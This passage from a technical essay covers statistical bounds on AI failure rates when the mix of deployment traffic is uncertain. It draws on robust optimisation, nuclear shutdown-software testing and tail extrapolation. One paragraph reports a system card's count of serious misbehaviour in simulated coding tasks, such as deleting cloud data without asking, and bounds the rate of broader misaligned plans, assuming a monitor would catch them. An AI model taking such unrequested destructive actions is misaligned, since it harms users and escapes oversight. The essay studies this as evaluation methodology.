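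The choice matters even more if the analyst puts the limit on the severity scores within a category instead of on the mix. Blanchet and Murthy start from a distribution with tail shape ξ = 0 and show that the worst case within any Kullback–Leibler limit, however small, has ξ = 1, which is a very heavy tail. They prefer the Rényi divergences, a related family with an adjustable order. The worst case doubles ξ at order 2 and raises it by a quarter at order 5, so ξ = 0 stays at 0.

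Relative caps are not always better than absolute limits, because they depend entirely on the estimated share. If the log has ten agent tasks but their real share is 0.0011, the real mix lies far outside the set in which no share more than doubles. If a category has never appeared in the log and its estimated share is zero, only absolute limits allow for it. Doubling zero still gives zero, and under a Kullback–Leibler limit any positive share would make the divergence infinite.

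The set with separate limits is probably the most defensible, because the developer has to state and justify the largest believable share for each dangerous category. A developer who sets a single distance instead makes this choice implicitly. A divergence of 0.01, for example, implies that agent tasks will stay below 0.38% of use, which the developer may not realize.

Developers also benefit from choosing a small set of plausible mixes, or one centred on a favourable mix. deVadoss proposes fining them according to the squared differences between each category's declared share and its actual share of traffic. In 500 simulated deployments with eight categories, developers whose true failure rate was over the legal limit could pass 46% of the time by declaring a favourable mix. With the fine weighted at ten times the value of passing, this fell to 0.2%.

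However, the simulated failure rates were between 1% and 12%, and misreporting a rare category barely changes the squared differences. If the imaginary assistant's developer declared no agent tasks and counted them as chat, the declaration would hide 78% of the failures but raise the expected fine by only about a five-millionth of the value of passing.

### Finding the worst group without fixed categories

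*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) covers the case where nobody has defined the groups in advance. The analyst chooses some attributes, such as age and race, and a minimum group size α, measured as a fraction of the data. The analyst then estimates the average loss (a score for how wrong the model's answer is) in the worst group of at least that size. As with the cap on growth, this worst-group average is the conditional value at risk.

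Taking the fraction α of cases with the highest losses confuses chance failures with dangerous kinds of input. Suppose a model fails at random on 1% of inputs. The worst 5% of outcomes then have a failure rate of 20%, even though no kind of input is more dangerous than any other. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) already made this distinction for training models in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*. They protect groups with a high expected loss, and warn that groups with a high observed loss may only reflect noise.

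Li and colleagues therefore estimate the expected loss first:

1. On one part of the data, they fit a second model that predicts the loss from the attributes.
2. On the rest, they find the α of cases with the highest predicted losses and average the predictions.
3. They add the average difference between the observed and predicted losses in that group, which corrects for errors in the predictions.

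They repeat this with the parts swapped, average the results and calculate a confidence interval. The method can also run in reverse, to find the smallest group size at which even the worst group's loss is acceptable.

One test of the method used 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can vary tenfold between people. Four kinds of model predicted the dose about equally well, both on average and for the worst 5% of patients, which was an argument for using the simplest, linear regression. But the loss for that worst 5% was as much as six times the average, so none of the models was safe for everyone.

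In a second experiment, four models sorted satellite images into 62 kinds of land use. Li and colleagues evaluated the models on images from 2013 or earlier and compared the results with performance on images from 2016 to 2018. A lower loss means better performance.

| Model | Average loss, older images | Average loss, 2016–18 | Loss on African images, 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 |
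| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 |

On the older images, DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but CLIP WiSE-FT had the best estimated performance on the worst groups. CLIP WiSE-FT then did best on the later images, especially in Africa. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset and four models, and the researchers included CLIP because earlier work had already found it robust.

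The method suits groups of a few per cent. The error bounds grow in proportion to 1/α, so they are 500 times wider for a group of 0.01% than for one of 5%. The worst 5% of the warfarin patients is about 240 people, while 0.01% of the 11,483 older satellite images is one image. The developer still has to define and separately test a category as rare as the imaginary assistant's agent tasks.

### Uncertain category failure rates

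The bounds for the imaginary assistant used the true failure rates θ_k, but a developer has only estimates. The simplest fix is to replace each θ_k with an upper confidence bound U_k and maximise Σ w_k U_k over the plausible set of mixes.

If each of the four category bounds has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low can be nearly 20%. To keep that overall chance to at most 5%, the developer can allow each bound only a 1.25% chance of being too low. If none of the four is too low, the bound on the total holds for every mix in the set at once.

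Splitting the permitted error across categories raises each category's upper bound only moderately. If a category has ten failures in 10,000 agent tasks, its upper bound is 1.70 × 10⁻³ with a permitted error of 5% and 1.97 × 10⁻³ with 1.25%. With 50 categories and an error of 0.1% each, the bound is 2.41 × 10⁻³.

Suppose tail estimates give upper bounds for chat, coding and medical crises that are ten times the true rates. If no share of the mix more than doubles, the highest total is 8.7 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ when the rates are known. Upper bounds on these rates from failure-free tests would be much higher.

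If the plausible set is estimated from data, it can be wrong too, so the developer can allow a 2.5% chance of error for the shares and 2.5% for the rates. In the example with ten agent tasks in a log of 100,000 uses and ten failures in 10,000 tested agent tasks, the agent-task share is at most 1.84 × 10⁻⁴ and the failure rate is at most 1.84 × 10⁻³. Agent tasks therefore contribute at most 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, and with the other categories held fixed, the total is at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁷. The Bayesian interval from the same data ended at 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. The worst-case bound is higher because it allows the share and the rate to be at their limits together, but it doesn't require a prior or the assumption that the two errors are independent.

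The developer does not need to divide the 5% chance of error between the categories if the test results do not affect the mix. The real mix is then one fixed but unknown member of the plausible set. The developer can calculate an ordinary 95% bound on the total for each plausible mix and report the highest. The highest bound is too low only if the bound for the real mix is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time. The argument fails if the results affect the mix, for example because the developer advertises the product for the tasks on which it did well.

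Bounding the total over every plausible mix doesn't cover a change in the failure rates themselves. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests predictions of how language models will do on two altered versions of MATH, a set of mathematics problems. One changes details such as the numbers, and the other changes the logic. Predictions that used a standard correction for observed differences were too optimistic on both. A worst-case bound that also allowed for unobserved differences reached the true performance once their assumed strength was high enough. The analyst has to choose that strength, just as the developer has to choose which mixes are plausible.

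### A limit for each category and no total

If every mix is plausible, T_max is the highest failure rate of any category. A developer who accepts this premise can set a limit τ and check that every category's failure rate is below it, without reporting a total.

This approach is useful because it requires no traffic data. If every category's failure rate is below τ, so is the total for any mix, including one in which users seek out failures. It also protects small groups, because a low average can't hide a high failure rate in one of them. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) raises the same concern about benchmarks, whose overall score may not represent the different subjects they cover.

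deVadoss gives a synthetic example with a limit of 5%. A group with 1% of the traffic fails 15% of the time, and everything else fails 2% of the time. An audit of 400 random uses would approve this system with 85% probability, and an audit of 1,600 would almost certainly approve it. A separate check that had an 80% chance of approving a group with a 2% failure rate would need 312 tests from that group. Collecting those from random traffic takes about 31,200 uses, although a developer who can produce the right tasks directly needs only the 312.

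A rule that approves a model only if every category's 95% bound is below τ needs no correction for the number of categories. A bad model has at least one category with a failure rate above τ, and the rule can approve the model only if that category's bound falls below τ, which happens at most 5% of the time. A developer who wants to announce which individual categories passed needs to divide the allowed error among the categories, as deVadoss does for groups.

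However, the limit gives very little information about how much harm to expect. For the imaginary assistant, the maximum of 10⁻³ would allow a million failures per billion uses, but the expected number is 129. A limit of one in a million for each category would block the assistant because of its agent tasks, even though its total failure rate is about an eighth of that limit.

The maximum also depends on how finely the developer divides the traffic. Suppose the agent tasks consist of ten equally common kinds, nine with a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ and one with 9.1 × 10⁻³. The average is still 10⁻³ and the total is unchanged, but the maximum is about nine times as high. Splitting a category can never lower the maximum, because at least one part must fail at least as often as the whole category. If the developer keeps splitting until each category is a single prompt, the maximum is the failure rate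 on the worst prompt anyone could write, which may be close to 1.

Li and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they added the correct answer to the attributes that define the groups, which made the worst group's loss much higher. A limit on how much traffic moves is also sensitive to splitting categories, since its formula contains θ_max. A cap on relative growth is safer because if no category's share more than doubles, the total at most doubles, however many categories there are.

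Noise also raises the highest estimated rate. If 20 categories all have a true failure rate of 10⁻³ and each gets 10,000 tests, the expected number of failures is ten per category, but the highest of the 20 counts will average about 16, which makes the worst category look 60% more dangerous than it is. The relative bias is larger for rarer failures. If the true rates were all 10⁻⁵, there would be an 86% chance of at least one failure, and any category with a failure would have an estimated rate at least ten times too high. Running new tests on the category that looked worst gives an unbiased estimate of its failure rate, though another category may have a higher true rate.

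Hospital data show how hard it can be to identify the worst group. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measured how well a model ranked patients by their risk of dying in hospital, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Patients aged 18 to 30 and those aged 75 to 90 both scored 0.73, the lowest of any age group. But the 95% interval was 0.64 to 0.80 for the younger group and 0.70 to 0.75 for the older one, so the younger group might be much worse off than the older one, or might not be the worst. Training models to do well on the worst group rarely beat ordinary training, and the researchers concluded that improving results for such groups may take more or better data.

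A developer could make the approach less strict by setting a different limit for each category, such as 10⁻³ for agent tasks and 10⁻⁸ for chat. But the main reason to tolerate a failure rate 100,000 times higher in agent tasks would be that they are rare, so the limits would still depend on an assumption about the mix.

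## The case for testing so that the mix matters less

A developer who has not yet run the tests can plan them so that errors in each category's assumed share affect the estimated failure rate less. The bound over every plausible mix is calculated from whatever tests exist, so if some category has had very few, a small rise in its share can make the bound too loose to be useful. Engineers who test reactor shutdown software have worked out how many extra tests prevent this.

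### Shutdown software at Sizewell B

A nuclear plant's protection system watches readings such as temperature, pressure and neutron flux, and shuts the reactor down if they leave the safe range. Engineers call each occasion on which it has to act a demand. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, they ran the protection software through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim that it fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. If N independent tests match the mix of real demands and none fails, the upper confidence bound q on the failure rate solves

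(1 − q)^N = α

where α is the permitted chance of error. For 5,000 tests and α = 0.01, q is about 9.2 × 10⁻⁴, just under the target.

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) goes through the conditions that the safety standard IEC 61508 attaches to this calculation. Reactor software meets most of them easily. The system resets after each shutdown, so every test starts from the same state. The correct response to a simulated accident is to shut down, so a failure is easy to recognise. If a test does fail, the engineers correct the software and restart the testing from zero.

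The tests must come in the same proportions as real demands, which is hard to achieve because plants differ and nobody knows exactly how often each kind of accident will begin.

### A bound that works for any mix

Suppose the engineers run n_k tests in each category k and see no failures. If the category failure rates are θ_1 to θ_K, the chance of this result is

(1 − θ_1)^(n_1) × … × (1 − θ_K)^(n_K)

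Bishop and Povyakalo's confidence region contains every list of failure rates that gives the tests a chance of at least α of finishing without a failure. If the true list is outside the region, this result had a chance of less than α. The bound on the total failure rate is the largest value of Σ w_k θ_k in the region.

The definition of the region does not use the shares, so the bounds for all possible mixes hold at once, even if the test results influence how people use the system.

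A computer can find the largest total directly, but a slightly looser version gives a formula. Since (1 − θ)^n is never larger than e^(−nθ), replacing each factor with the exponential can only enlarge the region, which errs on the safe side. Taking logarithms gives the condition

n_1θ_1 + … + n_Kθ_K ≤ ln(1/α)

This works like a budget of ln(1/α), which is about 3.0 for 95% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. If category k contributes c_k = w_kθ_k to the total, it uses c_k × n_k/w_k of the budget. The total is largest when the budget goes first to the category with the fewest tests relative to its share. Once that category's failure rate reaches 1, its contribution equals its whole share, and the remaining budget goes to the category with the next fewest. Bishop and Povyakalo compare this to filling bins.

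With at least ln(1/α) tests in the first category (three for 95% confidence, five for 99%), the budget runs out before that bin is full. The bound is then

T ≤ max(w_k/n_k) × ln(1/α)

The Fay–Feuer method, which comes from another field with a very different problem, gives exactly this number when there are no failures. Its gamma distribution then has mean R and standard deviation R, where R is the largest w_k/n_k, so the 95th percentile is R × ln 20.

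The formula also works with hours of failure-free running in place of test counts, and is then exact. This version may suit agents that run for hours at a time.

### The cost of a mismatch

When the tests match the mix, w_k/n_k equals 1/N in every category, and the bound is ln(1/α)/N. Otherwise it is larger by a scale factor

S = max(w_k/t_k)

where t_k = n_k/N is category k's share of the tests. The developer has run N tests but can claim only as much as N/S matching tests would support. All the tests in the worst category count. In the others, only as many count as fit the new mix, and the rest are surplus. Earlier researchers had suggested discarding tests that did not fit a new mix, and Bishop and Povyakalo's derivation justifies doing so.

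In the worked example, 3,000 tests are spread over five categories in the expected proportions, and none fails. Suppose category 3's share of the deployment mix is really 0.1 higher than expected and category 5's is 0.1 lower. The last column gives w_k/n_k × ln 20 for the new mix, and the largest entry is the bound.

| Category | Tests | Expected share | New share | w_k/n_k × ln 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
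| 1 | 234 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 540 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 0.0509 |
| 4 | 720 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.0008 |

The 95% bound rises from 1.0 × 10⁻³ to 50.9 × 10⁻³, a factor of 51, so the 3,000 tests bound the failure rate only about as tightly as 59 would. The exact calculation gives 40.1 × 10⁻³. The formula overshoots because, for six tests without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 50% on the failure rate, when the exact bound is 39%.

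An older formula by Ehrenberger, ln(1/α) × Σ w_k²/n_k, averages the ratios w_k/n_k instead of taking the largest. For the new mix it gives about 6.0 × 10⁻³, far below the exact bound, because averaging dilutes the large ratio for the one category that the engineers barely tested. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 2.07 × 10⁻³, apparently without the factor ln(1/α).)

### Extra tests for doubtful shares

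If a category's share might be higher than expected by an amount d, adding N × d tests there, where N is the number of planned tests, gives the category enough tests for the higher share, so the original bound still holds. For example, if d is 0.1 and 3,000 tests are planned, the category needs 300 extra tests.

Adding the extra tests only to category 3 removes the risk from underestimating that category's share. The worst remaining error of 0.1 is in category 1, which has only 234 tests. If its share rises to 0.178, the bound is 2.3 × 10⁻³. (The paper's table has 2.2 × 10⁻³, which looks like a misprint, since the text gives a factor of 2.3.) Adding 300 tests to every category restores the original bound of 1.0 × 10⁻³ for any mix in which no share exceeds its estimate by more than 0.1.

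That protection takes 4,500 tests in all. If the engineers had trusted the expected mix and divided 4,500 tests in proportion to it, they could have claimed a bound of 0.67 × 10⁻³. They give up a third of the bound's strength to guard against an error in the expected mix that could otherwise have made the bound some 40 times worse.

The cost follows a simple rule. Let u_k be the highest believable share of category k. For a target bound B, the category needs

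n_k = (u_k/B) × ln(1/α)

tests without a failure. The total is what a perfectly known mix would need, multiplied by the sum of the upper limits. In the example the limits add up to 1.5, hence the 50% increase. The limits set earlier for the imaginary assistant (0.95, 0.2, 0.002 and 0.0005) add up to about 1.15, so covering every mix within them takes only 15% more tests. If the developer can't rule out any mix, every limit is 1 and the multiplier is the number of categories. That is tolerable with four categories and hopeless with four hundred.

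Very rare categories need the fewest extra tests to protect. Bishop and Povyakalo consider one with an estimated share of 10⁻⁶ that might be 10⁻⁴ higher, which makes the scale factor 101. Suppose the developer runs five million tests in proportion to the estimated shares, five of them in this category, and none fails. The 99% bound is 9.2 × 10⁻⁷ if the estimate is right and about a hundred times higher if the share is at its limit. Adding 500 tests in this category, one for every 10,000 already planned, keeps the bound at 9.2 × 10⁻⁷ even if the share is at its limit.

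With only 5,000 tests, the same category would probably get none. But even if every case in it failed, the category would add only its own share, about 10⁻⁴, to the total failure rate. That is a tenth of a 10⁻³ target but 100 times a 10⁻⁶ target. A developer with a strict target therefore has much more reason to worry about tiny categories than the engineers at Sizewell B had.

When there are many rare categories, setting a minimum number of tests for each is simpler. Giving each of fifty rare categories at least five tests adds at most 250 tests to the roughly 4,600 needed for 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻³. The bound then stays valid as long as no rare category makes up more than 5/4,600, or about 0.1%, of deployment.

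A little evidence suggests that such minimums help with language models too. *FailureScope* (2026), which looks for the kinds of task on which models are weak, found that giving each group the same number of tests worked slightly better than allocating tests in proportion to group size, once there were at least 100 tests. Proportional testing neglected the small groups. With 25 tests or fewer, equal allocation left each of the 25 groups with about one test, too few to estimate anything.

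For software made of several components, the best test plan also depends on how the components fit together. Splitting the tests evenly is best when the components have interchangeable roles, as in a voting system. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) uses linear programming to find the best plan when their roles differ.

*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) applied a related idea to the sections of a program's code. Bishop measured how often each section of a reactor-shutdown program ran under different input patterns. Testing with mostly mid-range values and then operating with mostly extreme ones raised the bound 346-fold, because the tests had rarely run the code for extreme values. When the tests made all values equally likely, switching to either of the other two patterns raised the bound by at most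 21%. Bishop still thought it unwise to give up realistic testing, because his theory assumed, among other things, that every line of code was equally likely to contain a fault. A language model has no comparable sections, so its developer has to rely on categories of input.

### When tests do find failures

The bound assumes that testing finds no failures, but current language models do fail. The system card for GPT-6 Astra reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks. OpenAI defines this level of misbehaviour as misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

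Under the nuclear rule, the company would have to correct the model and restart the tests. This is harsher for a language model than for shutdown software, because retraining to fix one category can change the failure rates in all the others. The earlier chat tests would no longer count, even if the model had failed on a coding task.

The method can also be used for worse failures that have not yet occurred. None of the 54,218 tasks was flagged at the highest level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The 95% upper bound on the rate of such actions is 3.0/54,218, or about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ per task, if the monitor would have caught such a plan and real tasks resemble the simulated ones. OpenAI cautions that seeing no attacks in another of its tests does not establish how the model would behave in real settings.

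Extra tests make the mix matter less by lowering the upper bound on a category's failure rate, but they cannot lower it below the true rate, so the mix still matters when a category really is dangerous. The imaginary assistant's agent tasks, for example, have a true failure rate of 10⁻³ and a share of the mix somewhere between 0.00005 and 0.0005. Ten failures in 10,000 tests give an upper bound of 1.7 × 10⁻³ on their failure rate, so agent tasks add at most 8.5 × 10⁻⁷ to the total. With unlimited tests, that maximum would fall to 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the share is at the bottom of its range, however, agent tasks add only 5 × 10⁻⁸, a tenfold difference that more testing cannot narrow.

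To reduce the error that an uncertain mix causes in the overall failure rate, the developer has to make agent tasks safer or limit their use. If training cut their failure rate to 10⁻⁶, an error of 0.0001 in their share would change the total by 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 10⁻⁷. Testing helps by finding the faults to fix, but how well it does so also depends on the mix the tester plans for. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* gives an example with two modules and 40 tests, planned for equal use of both modules. If the first module actually gets 62% of the use, expected reliability ends up 3.4% short. The paper's remedy is a plan that does reasonably well over a range of mixes, even if it is not the best for any one of them.

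### Inputs within a category

Extra tests help only if they add new evidence, and repeated tests of similar inputs may add very little. In the chemical-hazard study by Tunctürk and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 7 of its 69 runs on chemicals with several hazard statements, and all seven failures were on the same chemical. The category's 10% failure rate averaged one chemical that the model usually got wrong with six that it always got right.

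Prompts that look equally safe can differ in the same way. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested two small models on 5,694 risky prompts, sampling five answers per prompt in the first run and 150 in a separate second run. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B had no failures on 4,923 prompts in the first run, but 790 of these produced at least one failure in the second. For Google's Gemma 3n E4B, 214 of 5,610 such prompts did. Qwen's overall failure rate barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%. Five answers per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the average failure rate over this set of prompts, but not to tell which prompts were safe.

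The differences were partly predictable from the prompts. A statistical model ranked Qwen's apparently safe prompts by risk, and 41% of the riskiest tenth had hidden failures, compared with 16% overall. If users drift towards that kind of prompt, the category's failure rate rises even though its share of the mix stays the same, and tests drawn from the old prompts don't protect against this.

A developer who adds tests to a category should therefore write new prompts instead of rerunning old ones. Suppose one prompt in a hundred always fails and the rest never do. Three hundred different prompts have a 95% chance of including at least one that fails. Running five prompts 60 times each also gives 300 tests, but it has a 95% chance of missing the problem.

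A language model may answer equivalent requests differently because of small changes in wording or layout. Zhao contrasts this with a calculator that treats a sum typed with or without spaces as the same. In one study he cites, reformatting a prompt without changing its meaning shifted the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points.

Reactor tests also start from a reset system, while an agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones. Statisticians can allow for some dependence between tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives conservative bounds for the case where no test fails, taking into account the assessor's doubts about whether the tests are independent. But allowing for dependence does not determine which prompts belong in the tests.

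Recognising a failure is also harder. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their automated judge with one author's ratings of 200 answers. The two agreed on 80%, and the judge missed about a quarter of the failures. If it misses the same share everywhere, the bound should be about 1.3 times higher. False alarms cause more trouble, because a single one interrupts a failure-free run until someone checks it by hand.

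### Testing for one failure in ten million

Targets for widely used models may have to be thousands of times stricter than the one at Sizewell B. Suppose the imaginary assistant's developer wants to show with 95% confidence that the total failure rate is below 10⁻⁷, for every mix within the upper limits already set. For agent tasks, the required number of tests without a failure is

n = (0.0005/10⁻⁷) × ln 20 ≈ 15,000

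The same calculation for the other categories gives the plan below. The last column is each category's number of tests multiplied by its true failure rate.

| Category | Upper limit on share | Tests needed without failure | Failures to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 0.95 | 28.5 million | 0.28 |
| Coding | 0.2 | 6.0 million | 0.6 |
| Medical crises | 0.002 | 60,000 | 0.6 |
| Long unsupervised agent tasks | 0.0005 | 15,000 | 15 |

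Agent tasks are the most dangerous category, but they need the fewest tests. Most of the 34.5 million tests go to chat, which also contributed the most to the Fay–Feuer bound. The chat tests alone would take over 20 times as many conversations as Williams and colleagues used in their whole replay study.

The assistant would also almost certainly fail this plan, because the expected number of failures on the agent tasks alone is 15. It should fail, since its true total of 1.29 × 10⁻⁷ is above the target. But even with a looser target, a system's true failure rate must be far below the claimed bound for it to be likely to pass without a failure. For a 90% chance of passing, the developer would have to accept a bound of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 120 times the true total. That plan needs only about 221,000 tests, of which 96 are agent tasks.

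The developer can get below that figure by allowing failures in the dangerous category and estimating that category's failure rate from them. The 28.5 million chat tests are harder to avoid without relying on a tail estimate.

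## How much the total depends on the share of the heaviest-tailed category

All five approaches require work on the mix, which is worthwhile only if getting the mix wrong can substantially change the total failure rate. A developer can weight by the best estimate if a plausible error in a share moves the total by a few per cent, but a single estimate is misleading if the error moves it tenfold.

### Absolute and relative errors

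Suppose a fraction δ of all traffic really belongs to category k, but the developer counted it in category j. Correcting the mistake raises w_k by δ and lowers w_j by δ, so the total changes by

ΔT = δθ_k − δθ_j = δ(θ_k − θ_j)

The total is linear in the shares, so this is exact for errors of any size.

To compare rare and common categories, it helps to express the errors as proportions. Let f_k = w_kθ_k/T be category k's fraction of the total, and suppose the category's true share is (1 + ε) times the estimate. Then δ = εw_k, and dividing by T gives

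ΔT/T = ε f_k (1 − θ_j/θ_k)

If category k is much more dangerous than the category that loses the traffic, the bracket is close to 1 and the relative change is about εf_k. Agent tasks cause 78% of the imaginary assistant's failures, so if their true share is 10% above the estimate, the true total is about 7.8% above its estimate.

Since f_k is at most 1, underestimating a dangerous category's share by some factor can't make the total wrong by a larger factor. The error looks amplified only when the error in the share is stated in percentage points. For example, an error of only 0.01 percentage points is as large as the agent tasks' entire share.

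The next table shows the effect of making both kinds of change to each category in turn, taking the traffic from the other three in proportion to their size. The relative change in the total is then ε(f_k − w_k)/(1 − w_k).

| Category | Fraction of total (f_k) | Change in T if share is 1% larger | Change in T if share is 0.01 percentage points larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 7% | −8.3% | −0.09% |
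| Coding | 8% | −0.02% | −0.002% |
| Medical crises | 8% | +0.08% | +0.8% |
| Long unsupervised agent tasks | 78% | +0.8% | +78% |

Chat is only an apparent exception. A 1% error in its share changes the total by 8.3% because it causes larger relative errors in the other shares. Raising chat from 0.9 to 0.909 leaves 0.091 for the three more dangerous categories instead of 0.1, which cuts each of their shares by 9%. A developer who checks only that chat's share is accurate to within 1% could still have a much larger relative error in those shares.

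An error in a category's failure rate has the same effect as an equal relative error in its share, because the total depends only on their product. If the agent tasks' share and failure rate are both three times too low, their contribution is nine times too low, and each error accounts for half of that on a logarithmic scale. What matters is therefore which of the two the developer knows less precisely. (A confidence bound can react more strongly than the total itself, as Bishop and Povyakalo's scale factor of 51 showed, because it also depends on how few tests a category had.)

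### How the heaviest tail takes over

For failures defined by a severity score above some level u, let S_k(u) be category k's exceedance probability. The exceedance probability for all uses is another weighted sum:

P(X > u) = Σ w_k S_k(u)

If category k has a positive tail shape ξ_k, S_k(u) is roughly proportional to u^(−1/ξ_k) at high levels. The ratio of category k's term to category j's is then roughly proportional to

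u^(1/ξ_j − 1/ξ_k)

If ξ_k is larger than ξ_j, the exponent is positive and the ratio grows without limit. The category with the largest ξ eventually produces almost all of the exceedances, however small its share. As its fraction f_k approaches 1, the total becomes proportional to its share, so doubling that share at most doubles the total.

Suppose 99.9% of uses fall in an ordinary category with ξ = 0.2 and 0.1% fall in a heavy-tailed category with ξ = 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that both categories have a scale σ of 1 and a threshold of zero, and that every score exceeds the threshold.

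| Score level u | Exceedance probability, all uses | Part from the heavy-tailed category | Effect of doubling its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 × 10⁻² | 0.3% | +0.2% |
| 20 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5% | +2.4% |
| 100 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 61% | +61% |
| 500 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 99% | +99% |

The heavy-tailed category accounts for very little of the total failure rate if catastrophe begins at a score of 20, but nearly all of it if catastrophe begins at 500. The two categories contribute equally at a score of about 85. If the heavy-tailed share were ten times smaller, that score would rise only to about 190, so even a poor estimate of the share gives a fair idea of where the heavy-tailed category starts to contribute more.

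This is hard to detect from test results. A million random tests would produce about 328 scores above 20, of which only eight would come from the heavy-tailed category. A single curve fitted to all 328 would mostly describe the ordinary category. If the curve matched the ordinary category's tail exactly, the estimated probability of a score above 500 would be about 10⁻¹⁰, roughly 170 times too low.

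The same holds for a continuous range of categories. *On Tail Decay Rate Estimation of Loss Function Distributions* (2023) shows that if every category has a positive ξ, the ξ of the combined distribution is never larger than the largest of these, and equals it when ξ varies continuously from one category to the next. However, this result describes the limit, which a real deployment may never reach. *Extreme value analysis for mixture models with heavy-tailed impurity* (2021) studies samples that contain a rare component with a heavy but capped tail. If the expected number of cases from that component stays bounded as the sample grows, the light-tailed component determines how the maximum behaves. A few draws from a heavy-tailed category will usually be unremarkable, because extreme scores are rare even within that category.

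### How severe the worst cases are

The share matters much less if the developer asks how severe the worst one in a million uses will be. Suppose the heavy-tailed category supplies nearly all of the extreme scores. The level that a fraction p of all uses exceeds is then

u_p = (σ/ξ)[(w/p)^ξ − 1]

Multiplying the share w by (1 + δ) multiplies (w/p)^ξ by (1 + δ)^ξ. Far out in the tail, the −1 is negligible, so the level rises by about the same factor. With ξ = 0.5, doubling the share multiplies the level by 1.41, and overestimating the share tenfold multiplies it by 3.2. With ξ = 0.2, the factors are 1.15 and 1.6. At ξ = 0, doubling the share adds 0.69σ to the level instead of multiplying it.

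An insurer setting aside money for a one-in-a-million loss therefore needs only a rough estimate of the share. A developer who defines catastrophe as a fixed event, such as a deleted database, needs a more accurate one, because the probability of that event rises in proportion to the share.

### Share error against shape error

For a generalised Pareto tail, the probability of a score more than x scale units above the threshold is (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ). The table shows what happens if a tester estimates ξ as 0.3 when the true value is 0.4.

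| Distance above threshold (x) | Exceedance probability, ξ = 0.3 | Exceedance probability, ξ = 0.4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 × 10⁻² | 6.4 × 10⁻² | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 4.1 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 57 |

An error of 0.1 in ξ does as much damage as a twofold error in the share at 12 scale units, and as much as a tenfold error at 120. The reason is that the effect of a share error levels off, while the effect of a shape error keeps growing with distance. For a small change in ξ, the relative change in the exceedance probability is that change multiplied by

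ln(1 + ξx)/ξ² − x/(ξ(1 + ξx))

With ξ = 0.3, this multiplier is about 12 at x = 20 and 27 at x = 100, and it has no upper limit.

An error of 0.1 is also ordinary, as Zhou's sample-size calculation showed. Under the usual large-sample formulas for fitting the curve, if N scores lie above the threshold and ξ is near 0.3, the standard error of the logarithm of the exceedance probability is about 13/√N at 20 scale units and 33/√N at 100. By comparison, the standard error of the logarithm of a share estimated from m independent logged cases is about 1/√m.

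With 100 scores above the threshold, one standard error in the exceedance probability is a factor of about 4 at 20 scale units and about 26 at 100. With ten logged agent tasks, one standard error in their share is a factor of 1.4. To estimate the exceedance probability that precisely, the tester would need about 1,800 scores above the threshold at 20 scale units and about 11,000 at 100.

When a developer has to extrapolate far beyond the highest scores, the tail fit is usually the main uncertainty, even if the share is estimated from only a handful of log entries. The share is the main uncertainty when the developer can count failures in the dangerous category directly or extrapolates only a short way. It can also be the main uncertainty for a new product, whose share may be a guess with a tenfold range.

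For the imaginary assistant, the main source of uncertainty differs between categories. Agent tasks fail often enough that their failures can be counted directly, and 10,000 runs give their failure rate with a standard error of about 32%. If the developer knows only that their share is between 0.00005 and 0.0005, most of the uncertainty about their contribution comes from the share. For chat, most of it comes from the failure rate. Chat's share of 0.9 is probably accurate to within a few per cent, but its failure rate of 10⁻⁸ has to come from a tail estimate. If that estimate were a hundred times too low, chat alone would cause 900 failures per billion uses, seven times the assistant's supposed total.

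The two errors also interact, because the fraction f_k depends on the fitted tails. In the two-category example, the heavy-tailed category supplies 61% of the scores above 100. If the tester had estimated its ξ as 0.3 instead of 0.5, the category would seem to supply only 4%, and the developer would conclude that its share hardly mattered. It is safer to recalculate each category's fraction with several plausible values of ξ before deciding which shares to measure.

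### Forecasts of the worst query

Most published tests of tail extrapolation for language models avoid the problem of shares by drawing the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest risk among n queries by extending a straight line through the ten highest test scores. The score of a query with a probability p of producing a particular harmful response is

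ψ = −ln(−ln p)

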